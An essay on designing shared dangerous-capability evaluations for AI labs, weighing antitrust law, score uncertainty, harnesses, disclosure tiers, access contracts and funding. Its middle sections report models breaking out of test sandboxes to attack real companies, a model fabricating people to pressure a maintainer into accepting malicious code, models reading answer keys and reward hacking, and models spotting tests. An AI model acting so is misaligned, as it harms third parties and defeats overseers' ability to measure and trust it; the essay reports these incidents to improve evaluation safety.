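Supporters of an exemption point out that the government cannot promise labs that nobody will sue them, because its guidelines bind neither private plaintiffs nor state attorneys general. Private citizens, for example, filed *Buist* six days after Amodei's essay. Just Security adds that labs sometimes need to act together to do something the government wants. If several labs were willing to give the government 90 days of access to new models, instead of the 30 in the June executive order, each might hold back for fear of losing customers to the others, and an agreement to wait together would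 look like a limit on output. The article is by advocates who wrote their own legislative proposal and advised the bill's sponsors, but this part of the argument holds regardless of who makes it.

Felstead has proposed several ways to provide protection:

- Congress could amend the 1993 Act, which excludes agreements to limit output, so that it covers limits demonstrably linked to reducing a risk. Any such limit would be temporary, transparent and open to review.
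- Congress could pass an exemption modelled on the 2015 cybersecurity law, as the Schiff-Banks bill does.
- The agencies could issue new guidelines that explain how they will treat safety research, or encourage labs to request business reviews.
- Congress could require every lab to stop when a model crosses a set threshold. Labs that obey a law are not conspiring, so the antitrust problem would mostly disappear. Felstead calls this the cleanest solution but the least likely in the near term.

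*AI & Antitrust* (2026), from the US Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, quotes the answers of antitrust experts, most of whom wanted guidance without an antitrust exemption. They argued that Congress could write rules that new technology soon makes obsolete, and that agencies can change or withdraw guidance much more easily than Congress can amend a law. One expert recalled the long history of industries setting anticompetitive standards in the name of safety, but thought prompt answers to requests for business reviews or advisory opinions might help. Another thought a standards organisation could deal with safety concerns under current law.

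The Chamber does not name the experts or say how many there were, so the survey is more useful for its arguments than as a measure of opinion. The survey also asked about slowing or coordinating the release of new capabilities, which is the hardest case. Experts who think existing law can handle even that would presumably have fewer doubts about a shared test. One of the experts pointed out a limit to guidance. After *Professional Engineers*, it is doubtful whether agencies or courts may accept less competition in exchange for greater safety, so guidance could clarify what labs may do but could not make an agreed pause legal.

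Critics of the labs fear that safety rules will protect the companies that write them. Ferguson warns that regulations create "barriers to entry" for newcomers, while an exemption lets the established labs cooperate, protected from new competition. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request for an exemption a ruse. Lina Khan, who chaired the FTC before Ferguson, told ABC News (2026) that self-regulation by big technology companies had been "a proven failure" and called on Congress to act.

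The finance industry provides some evidence that cooperation among competitors can protect their market positions. SWIFT's member banks kept La Poste off the network, and investors accused dealers of using ISDA and Markit to keep exchanges out of credit default swaps. If the leading AI labs agreed to slow down together, they would also preserve their positions relative to one another.

Ferguson's argument depends on combining an exemption with regulation, however. An exemption without regulation would help newcomers, who could carry on while the leading labs slowed down. The argument is strongest against agreed delays and expensive tests that a government requires, and weak against a cheap, published test that any company can run.

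### What a common evaluation can already include

Labs could set up a common evaluation under existing US law without waiting for this dispute to be resolved. They could jointly pay for a test, write it and publish whatever is safe to publish. They could agree on a harness, a scoring method and a reporting format, and define capability levels without attaching any duty to them. Each lab could hire the same third-party evaluator, publish its own scores and give fuller results to the government. After seeing the results, each could independently decide to delay a release, even if it knows the others are considering the same thing.

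A shared evaluation would still be subject to the rule of reason, so the labs would need safeguards. The main ones are involving outsiders in writing the test, letting non-members use it on fair terms, and keeping prices, customers and launch dates out of the discussions. A founding lab should not be able to rule on a rival's score. The American Society of Mechanical Engineers lost its case against Hydrolevel because it let a competitor influence a ruling on Hydrolevel's product.

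A testing programme is fairly well suited to the legal procedures that frustrate researchers with an urgent warning. A standing consortium would have a written agreement, so it could file a notice under the National Cooperative Research and Production Act of 1993 and avoid triple damages. A standards body with open procedures could file under the Standards Development Organization Advancement Act of 2004. The labs could also ask the Justice Department for a business review, which might take months, but they could write the test while they waited.

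## Why a capability test is harder to standardise than a payment

Labs could lawfully write a common test, but they would struggle to tell whether its results were right. When the furniture maker's bank sends €20,000 to the sawmill, SWIFT's computers reject the instruction at once if the amount is missing. If the bank gets the account number wrong, the sawmill soon complains that its money has not arrived. A capability score has no such check, because it estimates what a model could do for an attacker and there is no true figure to compare it with.

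In comments to NIST, the US standards agency, the Frontier Model Forum (2025) contrasted general-purpose models with an AI system that looks for pneumonia in X-rays. The X-ray system can make mistakes, but it only receives X-rays and its possible errors are well understood, so testers know what to check. People can ask a general-purpose model for anything, so testers first have to guess which abilities to look for.

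Even a simple percentage score is uncertain. *What information should AI evaluators share?*, a post by Canada's AI safety institute, gives the example of a model that answers 83 of 100 questions correctly. The 95% confidence interval, the range that plausibly contains the model's score on all questions of that kind, runs from 74% to 89%. For a rival that answers 87 correctly, the range is about 79% to 92%, so the test cannot show which model is stronger. Testers might need 600 questions for a four-point gap to be statistically significant. If the labs had agreed on a threshold of 85%, neither result would settle whether the model had crossed it.

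### Scores that depend on the harness and the budget

A payment instruction means the same thing whichever computer sends it, but a model's score can change a lot with the test setup. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) cites a UK AISI test on cyber ranges, simulated networks that a model tries to break into. When the testers raised the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens (the fragments of words that models read and write), performance improved by up to 59%. Performance was still rising at the largest budget, so the result is only a lower limit on the models' ability. An attacker with more money could presumably get better results from them.

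A test result depends on the software used to run the model, called the harness, as well as on the money spent. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 did better on the company's own cyber ranges when the harness condensed the model's earlier work, which preserved the important details as the task grew longer. A tester with a simpler harness would have reported a weaker model.

Testers also have to decide what counts as a success. METR measures a model's time horizon, the length of task it can complete at a given reliability, with length measured by how long the task would take a person. For GPT-5.4, the first estimate was about 13 hours. Human reviewers then found that the model had completed some tasks by exploiting flaws in them, which is known as reward hacking. Without those successes, the estimate fell to about 6 hours. Two evaluators who treated reward hacking differently could publish figures from the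 same runs that differ by a factor of about two.

OpenAI distinguishes between testing to compare models and testing to find the most a model can do. To compare models, evaluators should keep the tasks, scoring and budget the same and use either one harness or a fixed set. To find a model's upper limit, they should use the strongest realistic harness for that model. A lab needs the upper limit to decide whether its model has crossed a threshold, while outsiders want the comparison. A shared test may therefore have to be run twice, and the two runs would give the same model different scores.

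OpenAI suggests its own Codex program as a possible fixed harness for coding agents because its code is open to anyone. But a lab's own harness may suit its models best, so a rival with a lower score would have reason to object.

A low success rate can also mislead. Suppose a model completes an attack in 5% of attempts, and each attempt costs $200. An attacker who can tell when an attempt succeeds would pay $4,000 on average for one success, which may be cheap. OpenAI therefore recommends that evaluators consider reporting the expected cost of a success as well as the success rate.

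### Tests that models outgrow

Anthropic began running cyber evaluations in February 2025 with Cybench, a set of 40 challenges, according to its *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). By the time it assessed Claude Mythos 5 in 2026, it was also using benchmarks that test whether a model can find previously unknown security flaws. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports that GPT-5.5 was the second model to complete one of UK AISI's simulated attacks from beginning to end. Once several models can reliably finish a simulation, it no longer shows which is the most capable.

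A lab also becomes less sure of its conclusions about safety when models outgrow a test. In its August 2026 Risk Report, Anthropic said it did not believe that AI had yet doubled the speed of its own research, but it had become less confident of this because its most concrete task-based tests had begun to "saturate", as Benzinga (2026) reported. Once every model passes a test, the results are no longer reassuring, so the lab has to rely more on judgement.

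Finance standards change much more slowly than AI models do, and ISDA's Master Agreement went ten years between editions. A committee working at that speed would keep approving tests that the newest models had already passed. For example, a model had outperformed most experts on the Virology Capabilities Test by the time SecureBio published the results.

### Questions that leak

Published questions can end up in a model's training data, which is why SecureBio keeps part of its virology test private. Some evaluators add a distinctive string of characters to a published test to detect this, but the Canadian institute warns that it is hard to keep any public text out of training data. Developers can also use published questions to generate similar ones and train on those. The institute therefore recommends holding back a large share of each test.

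The held-back questions, which nobody outside the testing body has seen, can also indicate whether a model was trained on the published ones. If it answers 90% of the published questions correctly but only 65% of equally difficult held-back questions, the gap suggests that it was, and 65% is the better estimate of its ability.

An AI agent may also find the answers during the test. In August 2026 the US testing firm Frontier Security reported that Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese lab Moonshot AI, had done this on a UK AISI benchmark. According to ComplexDiscovery's *Recent AI evaluation incidents expose gaps in containment, configuration and evidence*, the testers had blocked most of the internet but left the code-sharing site GitHub open so the system could install software. Kimi K3 downloaded the benchmark's files from GitHub and read the answer key. In July, OpenAI's models had broken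 out of one of the company's own test environments, entered the systems of the AI hosting company Hugging Face and taken test answers from its database.

Models may also detect that they are being tested and behave differently than in ordinary use. A shared score would then measure only their behaviour in tests.

### From a score to a real attacker

Most benchmarks test the model alone, but the threat is usually a person using the model. A model that outscores virologists on written questions will not necessarily enable a novice to grow a virus. The novice may not know what to ask, may misunderstand the answer or may lack the manual skill to follow it. Uplift studies measure how much the model helps people.

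Uplift studies are hard to turn into a precise standard because people vary so much. Suppose 50 novices work with a model and 50 with web search, and 40% of the first group and 25% of the second complete a laboratory procedure. The measured uplift is 15 percentage points, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about −3 to +33. The researchers could not tell whether the model had passed a threshold of 10 or 20 points, or had helped at all. They would need about 660 people in each group to measure the uplift to within 5 points.

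Uplift studies can also be slow. Novices may need weeks or months to work through a realistic procedure, and the lab may have released a stronger model by the time they finish. A control group that searches the web now finds AI-written answers there, which changes the comparison. NAAIMES's *Best Practice* (2026), the guidance from the international network of government institutes, refers evaluators to the research organisation RAND for advice on these studies.

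### How much the labs can publish

Anyone can read the FpML specification, and a bank that finds a mistake can report it. A biological test can't always be published this openly, because it may contain knowledge that the testers want to keep from attackers. The Frontier Model Forum's *Preliminary Reporting Tiers for AI Bio Safety Evaluations* (2025) sorts information about such tests into three tiers.

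| Tier | Who sees it | What it contains |
|---|---|---|
| Public | Anyone | The research question, the general method, the models tested, a harmless sample question, the main findings and the study's limitations |
| Trusted networks | Government agencies, vetted researchers, other labs and key suppliers | The full threat description, detailed methods and analysis, and how the testers enhanced the model |
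| Private | The lab and others who need the information, such as an evaluator or a national security agency | Weaknesses that an attacker could exploit, specific training data and private question sets |

The right tier can depend on the result. A lab would normally name the model it tested, but the Forum advises against this if doing so would point attackers to an exploitable weakness. If a model crosses a threshold, the researchers may publish only the overall level of risk. This is sensible for a single report, but it would distort a public comparison of labs, because the most worrying results would tend to have the least detail.

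Many of the experts who advised the Frontier Model Forum wanted labs to publish their elicitation methods, but there was too little agreement to put these in the public tier. The Forum suggested that labs might instead publish a rough measure of effort, such as the hours they spent. That helps a little, but readers who cannot see the harness cannot tell whether a low score reflects a weak model or a weak test. Some experts also wanted more openness when a lab claims that a model lacks a dangerous ability, because outsiders need the details to check the claim and the details are less likely to help an attacker. The Forum's *Publications* list, which runs to July 2026, contains no later version of the tiers.

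Evaluators have argued for more disclosure. The Canadian institute wants openness to be the default, with exceptions for dangerous datasets, attack methods and questions that could leak into training. Even when a dataset is secret, it thinks evaluators should explain how they built and checked it, and perhaps publish some invented examples. The Forum releases information only when it is confident that doing so is safe. The two would probably make similar decisions about a recipe for a toxin, but different ones about elicitation methods.

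A second dispute concerns who controls publication. In September 2026 more than 100 people signed *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (AI Evaluator Forum, 2026), an open letter from a group of third-party evaluators. They asked labs to let outside evaluators work inside the companies, keep full editorial control, be open about their methods, findings and access, and report disagreements with one another and with the lab's staff. Four days later OpenAI published its own principles for outside assessors, which include time to fix a problem before the assessors publish it (Constantin, *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*, 2026).

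Delaying a report is reasonable when it would show attackers how to exploit a flaw, but harder to justify when the finding is merely embarrassing. Outsiders cannot easily tell which is the case, just as they could not easily check the rates that banks reported for LIBOR.

### When models under test attacked real systems

Running a cyber evaluation with a model's safeguards off can itself cause harm. In 2026 several models broke into real systems during such tests.

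Anthropic reported three such cases on 30 July, after reviewing 141,006 runs of its cyber evaluations. The models were doing capture-the-flag exercises, in which an agent breaks into a fictional network to retrieve a hidden piece of data. They had been told they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left them connected. In one exercise, the fictional target had the same name as a real company's website, and Claude attacked the real company and gained access to its database. In another, Claude uploaded a malicious package to the public library of Python software, where it was online for about an hour and 15 real systems downloaded and ran it.

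Anthropic later found a fourth case, from January 2026. It then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no others as serious. It had first blamed the incidents mainly on how the tests were set up, but by September it had concluded that the models had also been reckless and had explained away evidence that their targets were real.

One outside partner, the Tel Aviv security-testing company Irregular, had built all four of these tests. Irregular also ran the tests in which Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 and an OpenAI model attacked real targets. An Irregular spokesperson attributed the Meta case to the same problem with its test environment that Anthropic had disclosed.

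UK AISI's incident was different because its testers had deliberately turned on internet access so that agents could download tools as a real attacker would. According to UK AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), agents took 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 runs. Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of them, in nine of its 43 runs. In the most serious case, it tried to insert malicious code into a public software project and invented people to press its maintainer to approve the code. The maintainer refused, and UK AISI found no evidence of real harm. UK AISI's security team noticed unusual traffic on 28 July, three days after the activity began, and stopped the tests within about an hour.

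### Safer tests, and the risks of a single site

UK AISI now requires testers to justify internet access. It is also adding checks that each task can be solved in the intended way, and monitoring that can block an agent during a test. Some agents had wrongly concluded from a faulty prompt that they could succeed only by going outside the test. iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* reports that the institute also scanned around 40,000 old transcripts for similar behaviour.

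Anthropic paused outside cyber tests of unreleased models for "several weeks", according to Reuters. When it resumed them, it asked every organisation that tests such models with reduced cyber safeguards to follow a set of practices, which Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes:

- Evaluators run the test in a sealed environment, by default without internet access, and check the seal each time.
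- They first ask the model itself to look for ways out, under close supervision.
- They confirm that the task is solvable.
- They tell the model what it may and may not attack, as an instruction and not as a description of its surroundings.
- They monitor the model's reasoning, actions and network traffic, and stop the run if it goes outside the agreed limits.

OpenAI (2026) promised in August to review how it approves risky outside tests, including requests for internet access or weaker safeguards. It also said it would bring together government institutes, evaluators and other labs to improve shared practices. Irregular paused the affected tests, added safeguards and began writing a guide to running such tests safely.

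These changes will also affect scores. An agent that can download tools from the internet has a different harness from one that cannot, so results from a sealed test are not directly comparable with results from an earlier open one.

The incidents show why it would be risky to test every lab's models at one site. One evaluator's misconfiguration exposed models from three labs, and if that site had been the only one, closing it for repairs would have stopped all outside testing. During UK AISI's test, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol also reused a GitHub access token that another lab's agent had left in public. If agents can pass things on like this, a model's score may partly reflect a competitor's work. A single site would also hold every lab's strongest models with their safeguards off, which would make it an obvious target for thieves.

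The danger remains when tests are run in separate places. OpenAI's models escaped from the company's own environment, and some of the Anthropic cases went unnoticed for months. UK AISI, which has a dedicated security team, caught its incident in three days. These incidents are stronger evidence for common safety rules than for a common testing location.

### What can stay the same while the tests change

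The difficulties are mostly in the content of the tests and the harness. Labs could still standardise how evaluators run the tests, what they report and what access they get. ISDA did something similar when it kept the core of its contract fixed and let working groups revise the definitions for each product.

The government institutes' guidance already combines uniform marking with prompts that evaluators can adapt to each model. METR has shown how to change the tasks and still compare models. When it enlarged its task set and moved to the Inspect software, it announced the change and retested models under the new setup. This works only while evaluators can still access older models. UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) reports that the network's next guidance will focus particularly on agents, where the choice of harness matters most.

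OpenAI wants every report to state what claim the test supports, which model and harness the evaluators used, how much they spent and how they checked for misleading results. Much of this overlaps with STREAM, the reporting standard for chemical and biological tests. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) compared reports on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro with that standard, and found useful details in each that were missing from the other two. Since one lab was willing to publish each of these details, a common template could probably ask all three labs for them.

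The EU's code of practice asks labs to give outside evaluators "appropriate" access but doesn't explain what that means. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues propose three levels of access in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026). At the lowest level, evaluators can question the model and read its answers but learn little else about it. At the middle level, they can see some of its inner workings, such as the probabilities it gives to possible next words, and receive substantial information from the lab. At the highest, they can examine and retrain the model and have comprehensive information about it. A low score on a dangerous capability test would be weaker evidence of safety if evaluators had the lowest level of access than if they had the highest.

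Testing time also matters. Charnock and colleagues note that UK AISI and the evaluator Apollo Research each had less than a week to test Claude Sonnet 4.5.

Agreed levels would also make it easier to hold labs to their promises. In September 2026 Sam Altman pledged to let independent evaluators work inside OpenAI with the same access as employees. On 16 November OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the choice of assessors but argued that the terms fell short of Altman's pledge.

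Standard terms do less to protect evaluators' independence. The AI Evaluator Forum's standard, AEF-1, sets minimum conditions for outside evaluations. In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, Bak-Coleman (2026) objects that AEF-1's employment check misses people who recently worked for a lab or are waiting for a job offer from one. The Forum could close those gaps by rewriting the rules. He also objects that an evaluator who hopes to test a lab's next model has a reason to go easy on this one. No wording in a standard can remove that reason while the lab decides whom to invite back.

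## How a shared evaluation system for AI labs could be built

Evaluators would have less reason to go easy on a lab if someone other than the lab chose them, paid them or published their findings. Experience in the finance industry suggests five parts for a system that could provide this independence: a common access agreement, a common format for tasks and results, an identifier for each model version, a secure way to run tests, and published results that do not rely on the labs' own reports.

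People who design AI evaluation systems already borrow from finance, though mostly not from the examples discussed below. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google reportedly have in mind the body that oversees US brokers as a model for their planned standards organisation. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, draw lessons from the auditors who check companies' accounts. Gruetzemacher, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *An International Consortium for Evaluations of Societal-Scale Risks from Advanced AI*, look to the council that sets security standards for payment cards. The comparisons below with ISDA's contract, FpML, SWIFT, the Legal Entity Identifier and LIBOR are inferred from the finance record and do not come from these proposals.

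### An international consortium that nobody built

Gruetzemacher and colleagues saw that labs, evaluators and governments all had to deal with one another directly, through separate links much like those a shared payment system replaces. They wanted one central body to set standards, certify evaluators and assign them to models, so that a lab could not choose a lenient evaluator. They also considered hiding evaluators' identities from the labs, but doubted that this would work in such a small field.

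Labs might join the consortium without full rights. Members with no conflict of interest would make decisions and write standards, and the others would have only a passive role. The consortium would also set the price of each kind of evaluation to keep evaluators from all crowding into the same work. The authors recognised that this was price fixing and hoped that US antitrust law might make an exception. Without one, a court would probably condemn the arrangement outright.

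Three years later, separate bodies do parts of this work. Government institutes formed their own network in November 2024, labs share warnings through the Frontier Model Forum, and evaluators founded the AI Evaluator Forum in December 2025. Each deals mainly with one group, and none assigns evaluators to labs. Gruetzemacher and colleagues thought that if support was thin, the consortium could begin with a trial between a few willing evaluators and one lab, or with standards alone. ISDA began with standards alone, in the form of a list of definitions that each dealer could use in its own contract.

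### One access agreement instead of 48

The Frontier Model Forum has six members, and the AI Evaluator Forum had eight founders, including METR, SecureBio and RAND. If each of the eight evaluators signed a separate contract with each of the six labs to test its models, they would need 48 contracts. If all 14 organizations adhered to one shared text, as firms adhere to an ISDA protocol, each would need to do so only once. A ninth evaluator would then adhere once instead of signing six contracts.

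A common text would save less work than these numbers suggest, because each pair would still have to settle some details. Suppose a full contract takes 40 hours of legal work on each side, so 48 contracts take 3,840 hours. If 14 organisations instead each spend 40 hours studying the common text, and each of the 48 pairs spends a total of ten hours on a short schedule of its own details, the work takes 1,040 hours, a little over a quarter of the original total.

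Outside evaluations now run almost entirely under one-off, confidential contracts whose terms outsiders rarely see, according to Brundage and colleagues. The AI Evaluator Forum's AEF-1 standard lists minimum conditions that a common contract could adopt. Like an ISDA agreement, the contract could have a fixed text and a schedule for each pair. An invented draft might contain these terms:

| | Fixed text | Schedule |
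|---|---|---|
| Access depth | The lab provides the access level in the schedule and identifies the exact version it is providing. | Level 1, 2 or 3 |
| Time | The evaluator gets 20 business days. If the lab releases the model sooner, the evaluator reports how many days it had. | Any longer period |
| Confidentiality | The evaluator protects the lab's secrets for two years, and trade secrets for as long as they stay secret. The dates, access level and payment are public. | Extra security measures |
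| Publication | The lab has ten business days to point out errors, secrets or dangerous details. If the two sides disagree, an outside reviewer decides. | The reviewer's name |
| Liability | The evaluator pays for leaks and for tests that go outside the agreed limits. The lab cannot sue over its findings or over tests within those limits. | A cap on damages |
| Early ending | If the lab withdraws access, the evaluator can report this and publish what it has found so far, under the same rules. | A notice period |

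The three access levels come from Charnock and colleagues, who think level 1 might suit a minor update. At level 1, evaluators can test a version that hasn't been trained to refuse harmful requests, read its reasoning and switch off its filters. For a model with a big jump in capability, Charnock and colleagues suggest level 2, where evaluators can also train the model on their own data and see word probabilities, which reduce the amount of testing. If a model gives a dangerous answer once in a thousand attempts, evaluators may need many thousands of attempts to measure the rate, but with the probabilities they may need far fewer. Charnock and colleagues consider level 2 clearly within the labs' reach. As of January 2026, outside evaluators had not tried level 3 on a model whose owner keeps it private.

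The 20-day period comes from the EU's code of practice, which treats it as long enough for most evaluations. It is several times what outside evaluators have had with some Claude models. The draft does not stop a lab from releasing a model early, because labs that all promised to wait 20 days would be agreeing on a delay, which is the riskiest kind of agreement under antitrust law. Instead, the draft relies on embarrassment, since anyone who read the evaluator's report would see if the evaluator had only five days.

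The draft departs most from current practice in its publication term. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) reproduces excerpts from the company's contracts with evaluators. Under these terms, evaluators need OpenAI's written approval before they publish research on an unreleased model. Confidential information includes the model's outputs, the evaluator's own work on the model and the terms of the contract. One excerpt ends confidentiality after two years, except for trade secrets, and lets researchers publish results from the public version of a model. OpenAI says it reviews publications for confidentiality and accuracy, and several evaluators have published reports after such a review. But a right to approve, unlike a right to comment before a deadline, also lets a lab block a finding that is accurate but embarrassing. These excerpts are from November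 2025, and the terms OpenAI agreed with four assessors a year later may be different.

The liability term has to cover the kind of incident that happened in 2026, when models under test attacked real companies. The contract binds only the lab and the evaluator, so a company that a model attacks could still sue either of them. The contract can specify which of the two ultimately pays, and the obvious choice is the party that built the faulty test environment.

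ISDA's most valuable clause covers what happens when one party fails, and the term on ending a test early serves a similar purpose. A lab can put the most pressure on an evaluator by threatening to withdraw access mid-test. That threat is much weaker if the evaluator can report the withdrawal and keep its right to publish.

The access agreement's fixed roles would make it harder to spread than ISDA's contract. The lab always gives access and the evaluator always asks for it, whereas either side of a swap may end up owing money, so dealers and customers have some interest in fair terms. Labs also have no equivalent of the capital relief that banks received for using ISDA's netting clause. The nearest substitute may be the EU code's requirement of "appropriate" access. Charnock and colleagues believe their three levels match the standards that the code calls "best practice", "the state of the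 art" and "more innovative". If the European Commission accepted a signed common agreement as evidence of appropriate access, a lab would gain from signing even if no other lab did.

### A record that a second evaluator could check

The labs' own guidance identifies the need for a common format. According to the Frontier Model Forum's *Third-Party Assessments* (2025), evaluators' results are hard to compare because there are no technical standards, so they design and analyse their tests differently. Even scores on the same benchmark can cover different tasks. OpenAI has reported scores on 477 of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified, a test of programming ability, while Anthropic's newer scores cover all 500.

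Inspect and METR's format already let evaluators share tasks, and STREAM lists what a written report on chemical and biological tests should contain. What is missing is a short record of each result that a computer can read, as it can read a trade in FpML. An invented one might look like this:

```
claim:           the most the model can do
model:           Lab X, model 7, version 0413
safeguards:      all off
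harness:         Codex, condenses earlier work
budget:          100 million tokens per attempt, 10 attempts per task
access:          level 2, 23 business days
score:           12 of 20 tasks
disqualified:    2 more tasks, where the model exploited a flaw
refusals:        0 of 200 attempts
test awareness:  model's reasoning mentioned a test in 31 of 200 attempts
```

OpenAI already recommends that evaluators report most of this. The last field can change how a reader understands the score. Apollo Research tested whether GPT-5.5 would underperform on purpose if it knew that a high score might block its release. The model still answered correctly, which was reassuring, but in 52% of those samples and none of the comparison runs, its reasoning showed moderate or stronger signs that it suspected an alignment test.

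With FpML, two dealers each send a record of the same trade, and a matching service finds the differences. An AI test result is usually recorded by only one evaluator. Two evaluators could run the same tasks on the same version of a model and compare their records, which the Frontier Model Forum calls replication testing. The Forum reports that replication often uncovers scoring errors or shows that small changes in a question's wording affect the answers in surprising ways. But replication takes time and computing power, and models answer differently from one run to the next. If a model solved 12 of 20 tasks for the first evaluator and 10 for the second, both records could be correct, so a matching service would have to check whether the results were statistically compatible.

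### A code for exactly what the evaluator tested

The first fields of that record assume that a name such as "model 7, version 0413" always refers to the same system. But a lab may sell several systems under one product name and change them without announcing it. Brundage and colleagues call one version of this problem "configuration drift", in which the underlying model stays the same but the lab changes its instructions, filters, tools or the rules that decide which model answers a question. Any of these changes can make the system more dangerous after the test. An evaluator who tests only the main product will also miss any versions the lab runs for particular customers or its own staff.

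A public register could give each version a code, as the Legal Entity Identifier does for companies, and list the tests evaluators have run on it. The register would be easier to manage with separate codes for models and safeguard settings. A lab that can run five versions of a model under the same four settings would need 20 codes to name every combination, but only nine to name the versions and settings separately.

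Issuers of company codes can check a company's details against a government register. No such register exists for AI models, and only the lab knows which version it is running. Evaluators could check the version indirectly by recording how the tested model answers a fixed set of prompts and then putting the same prompts to the public product. A mismatch would show that something had changed, but not what. An early tool called stampr-AI already monitors labs' public services for such changes.

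The codes could also help with results that go out of date. Brundage and colleagues want an audit finding to expire automatically when an important assumption behind it stops being true. A register could apply this rule by marking a result as lapsed when a lab changes the model or its safeguards. Someone would still have to decide which changes matter, since labs make small ones all the time. The EU code has criteria for when a new model is "similarly safe" to an old one, and the register could start from those.

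### Running tests without handing over the model

A testing network would not need to hold the labs' models, just as SWIFT does not hold the banks' money. Each lab could keep its models on its own computers and offer a standard connection through which approved evaluators could run tests. This would avoid the risks of a single testing site.

The lab wants to protect its model, and the evaluator wants to keep its questions out of the lab's training data. A secure enclave, a sealed area inside a computer chip, could protect both. The lab would load the model, the evaluator would load the questions, and only the agreed results would come out. The software group OpenMined has tried this with Anthropic and UK AISI on Nvidia chips, but only with small systems that were not in commercial use. Charnock and colleagues add that the tools probably need to become more efficient for large computations,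 and that both parties still have to be online at the same time.

Until enclaves improve, labs could use methods from mergers, where buyers need to see a rival's secrets before the deal closes. Lawyers set up a "clean room" for the documents and a "clean team" to read them, and the team takes no part in decisions where the information would create a conflict of interest. An evaluator could likewise work at the lab on a computer that the lab supplies and monitors for theft, as long as the lab's researchers cannot see the questions.

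A common connection would also give every member a stake in each evaluator's security, as the theft from Bangladesh's central bank showed for SWIFT. Brundage and colleagues estimate that METR has about 21 to 50 staff and Apollo Research about 15 to 20. Organisations of that size would struggle to defend themselves against a government's hackers, who could steal more if the evaluators had deeper access. Even the word probabilities available at level 2 can reveal details of a model's design. The consortium would need minimum security rules with independent checks, and it would probably have to help small evaluators pay to meet them.

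The comparison with SWIFT is weakest on the resources needed. A payment instruction is a few lines of text that any bank's computer can process, but a cyber test may need a simulated network, special tools and days of computing, and somebody has to set this up at each lab.

### Results that labs do not report themselves

SOFR freed the dollar market from banks' own reports because it uses loans that firms make anyway. There is no such natural record for dangerous capabilities, and nobody wants to wait for one, so somebody has to run a test. Readers then need to know how much they can rely on it. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels for audits of labs:

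| Assurance level | Length | Problems it could detect | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Weeks to a few months | Dangerous abilities that standard tests bring out | $300,000–600,000 |
| 2 | Months or longer | Cherry-picked results; gaps between policy and practice in the areas examined | $1 million or more |
| 3 | Several years | Most concealment, including major training runs that the lab did not disclose | Several million dollars a year |
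| 4 | Continuous | Deliberate deception, including fairly small hidden training runs | Several million dollars a year |

The paper gives the costs as rough estimates with very high uncertainty. It recommends level 1 as a minimum for all the most capable AI systems and level 2 as a near-term goal for the companies closest to the frontier. It describes level 3 as very difficult at present and level 4 as infeasible, because level 4 would need tamper-proof records of what a lab's chips are doing.

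Charnock and colleagues' access levels describe what the lab hands over, while Brundage and colleagues' assurance levels describe how far a reader can trust the conclusion. An evaluator with deep access for three days could still offer only weak assurance. Assurance levels cover the company as well as the model, because a lab can run a well-behaved product and a much riskier internal system at the same time.

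LIBOR did not have even a level 1 audit, because no outsider tested the banks' figures. A level 1 audit would probably have missed the problem, since auditors at that level take most of the company's statements at face value. Level 2 auditors interview staff and read internal records, so they might have found the Barclays traders' requests, many of which were in writing.

For a common capability test, publishing the results matters as much as testing in depth. The evaluator could send its record of the test to the lab and the consortium on the same day, and the consortium could publish it after removing details that would help an attacker. The lab could then correct mistakes in the record but could not quietly drop a bad result.

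### Who would pay, vote and watch

If the six labs each released three major models a year and two evaluators tested each model, the 36 evaluations would cost about $16 million a year at the middle of the level 1 estimate, or $36 million at $1 million each. Even the lower figure is more than five times the Frontier Model Forum's revenue in 2025. But it comes to $2.7 million per lab, less than 0.1% of yearly AI spending at a company that spends $10 billion on AI over three years.

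The labs can afford it, so the harder problem is how the money reaches the evaluators.

| Who pays the evaluator | Advantage | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| The lab itself | Simple, and common already | The evaluator depends on the lab for more work |
| A pool that every lab pays into | No single lab can punish a tester | The labs can still cut the budget together |
| Insurers | They lose money if they underestimate the risk | Some refuse to cover harm from AI at all |
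| Business customers | They want to know that the model is safe | Each would prefer the others to pay |
| A government | It does not depend on the labs | It can threaten to cut the funding |

OpenAI offers to pay all its outside assessors and never makes payment depend on the results, but an assessor can still lose the next contract over a bad result. Brundage and colleagues think payment by insurers or regulators deserves particular attention, but they don't yet recommend a payment model because there is little evidence on what works. A shared fund would suit labs of different sizes if each lab's contribution rose with its use, as SWIFT's charges do. Evaluators would have to quote their own prices, because labs that agreed on a fee among themselves might face a price-fixing claim.

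Voting rights in a shared evaluation system need not depend on who funds it. The Agentic AI Foundation, which looks after shared software for AI agents, gives each of its eight top-tier members one seat on its technical committee. DBTA's *The Linux Foundation Announces the Formation of the Agentic AI Foundation* lists Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI among them. This works well enough for software that all the members use, but it would be a poor way to choose tests that affect how dangerous their own products look. It might be better for labs to vote on the budget and the access agreement, while evaluators and independent scientists vote on the tests. Labs would still comment on draft tests, because they know their models best.

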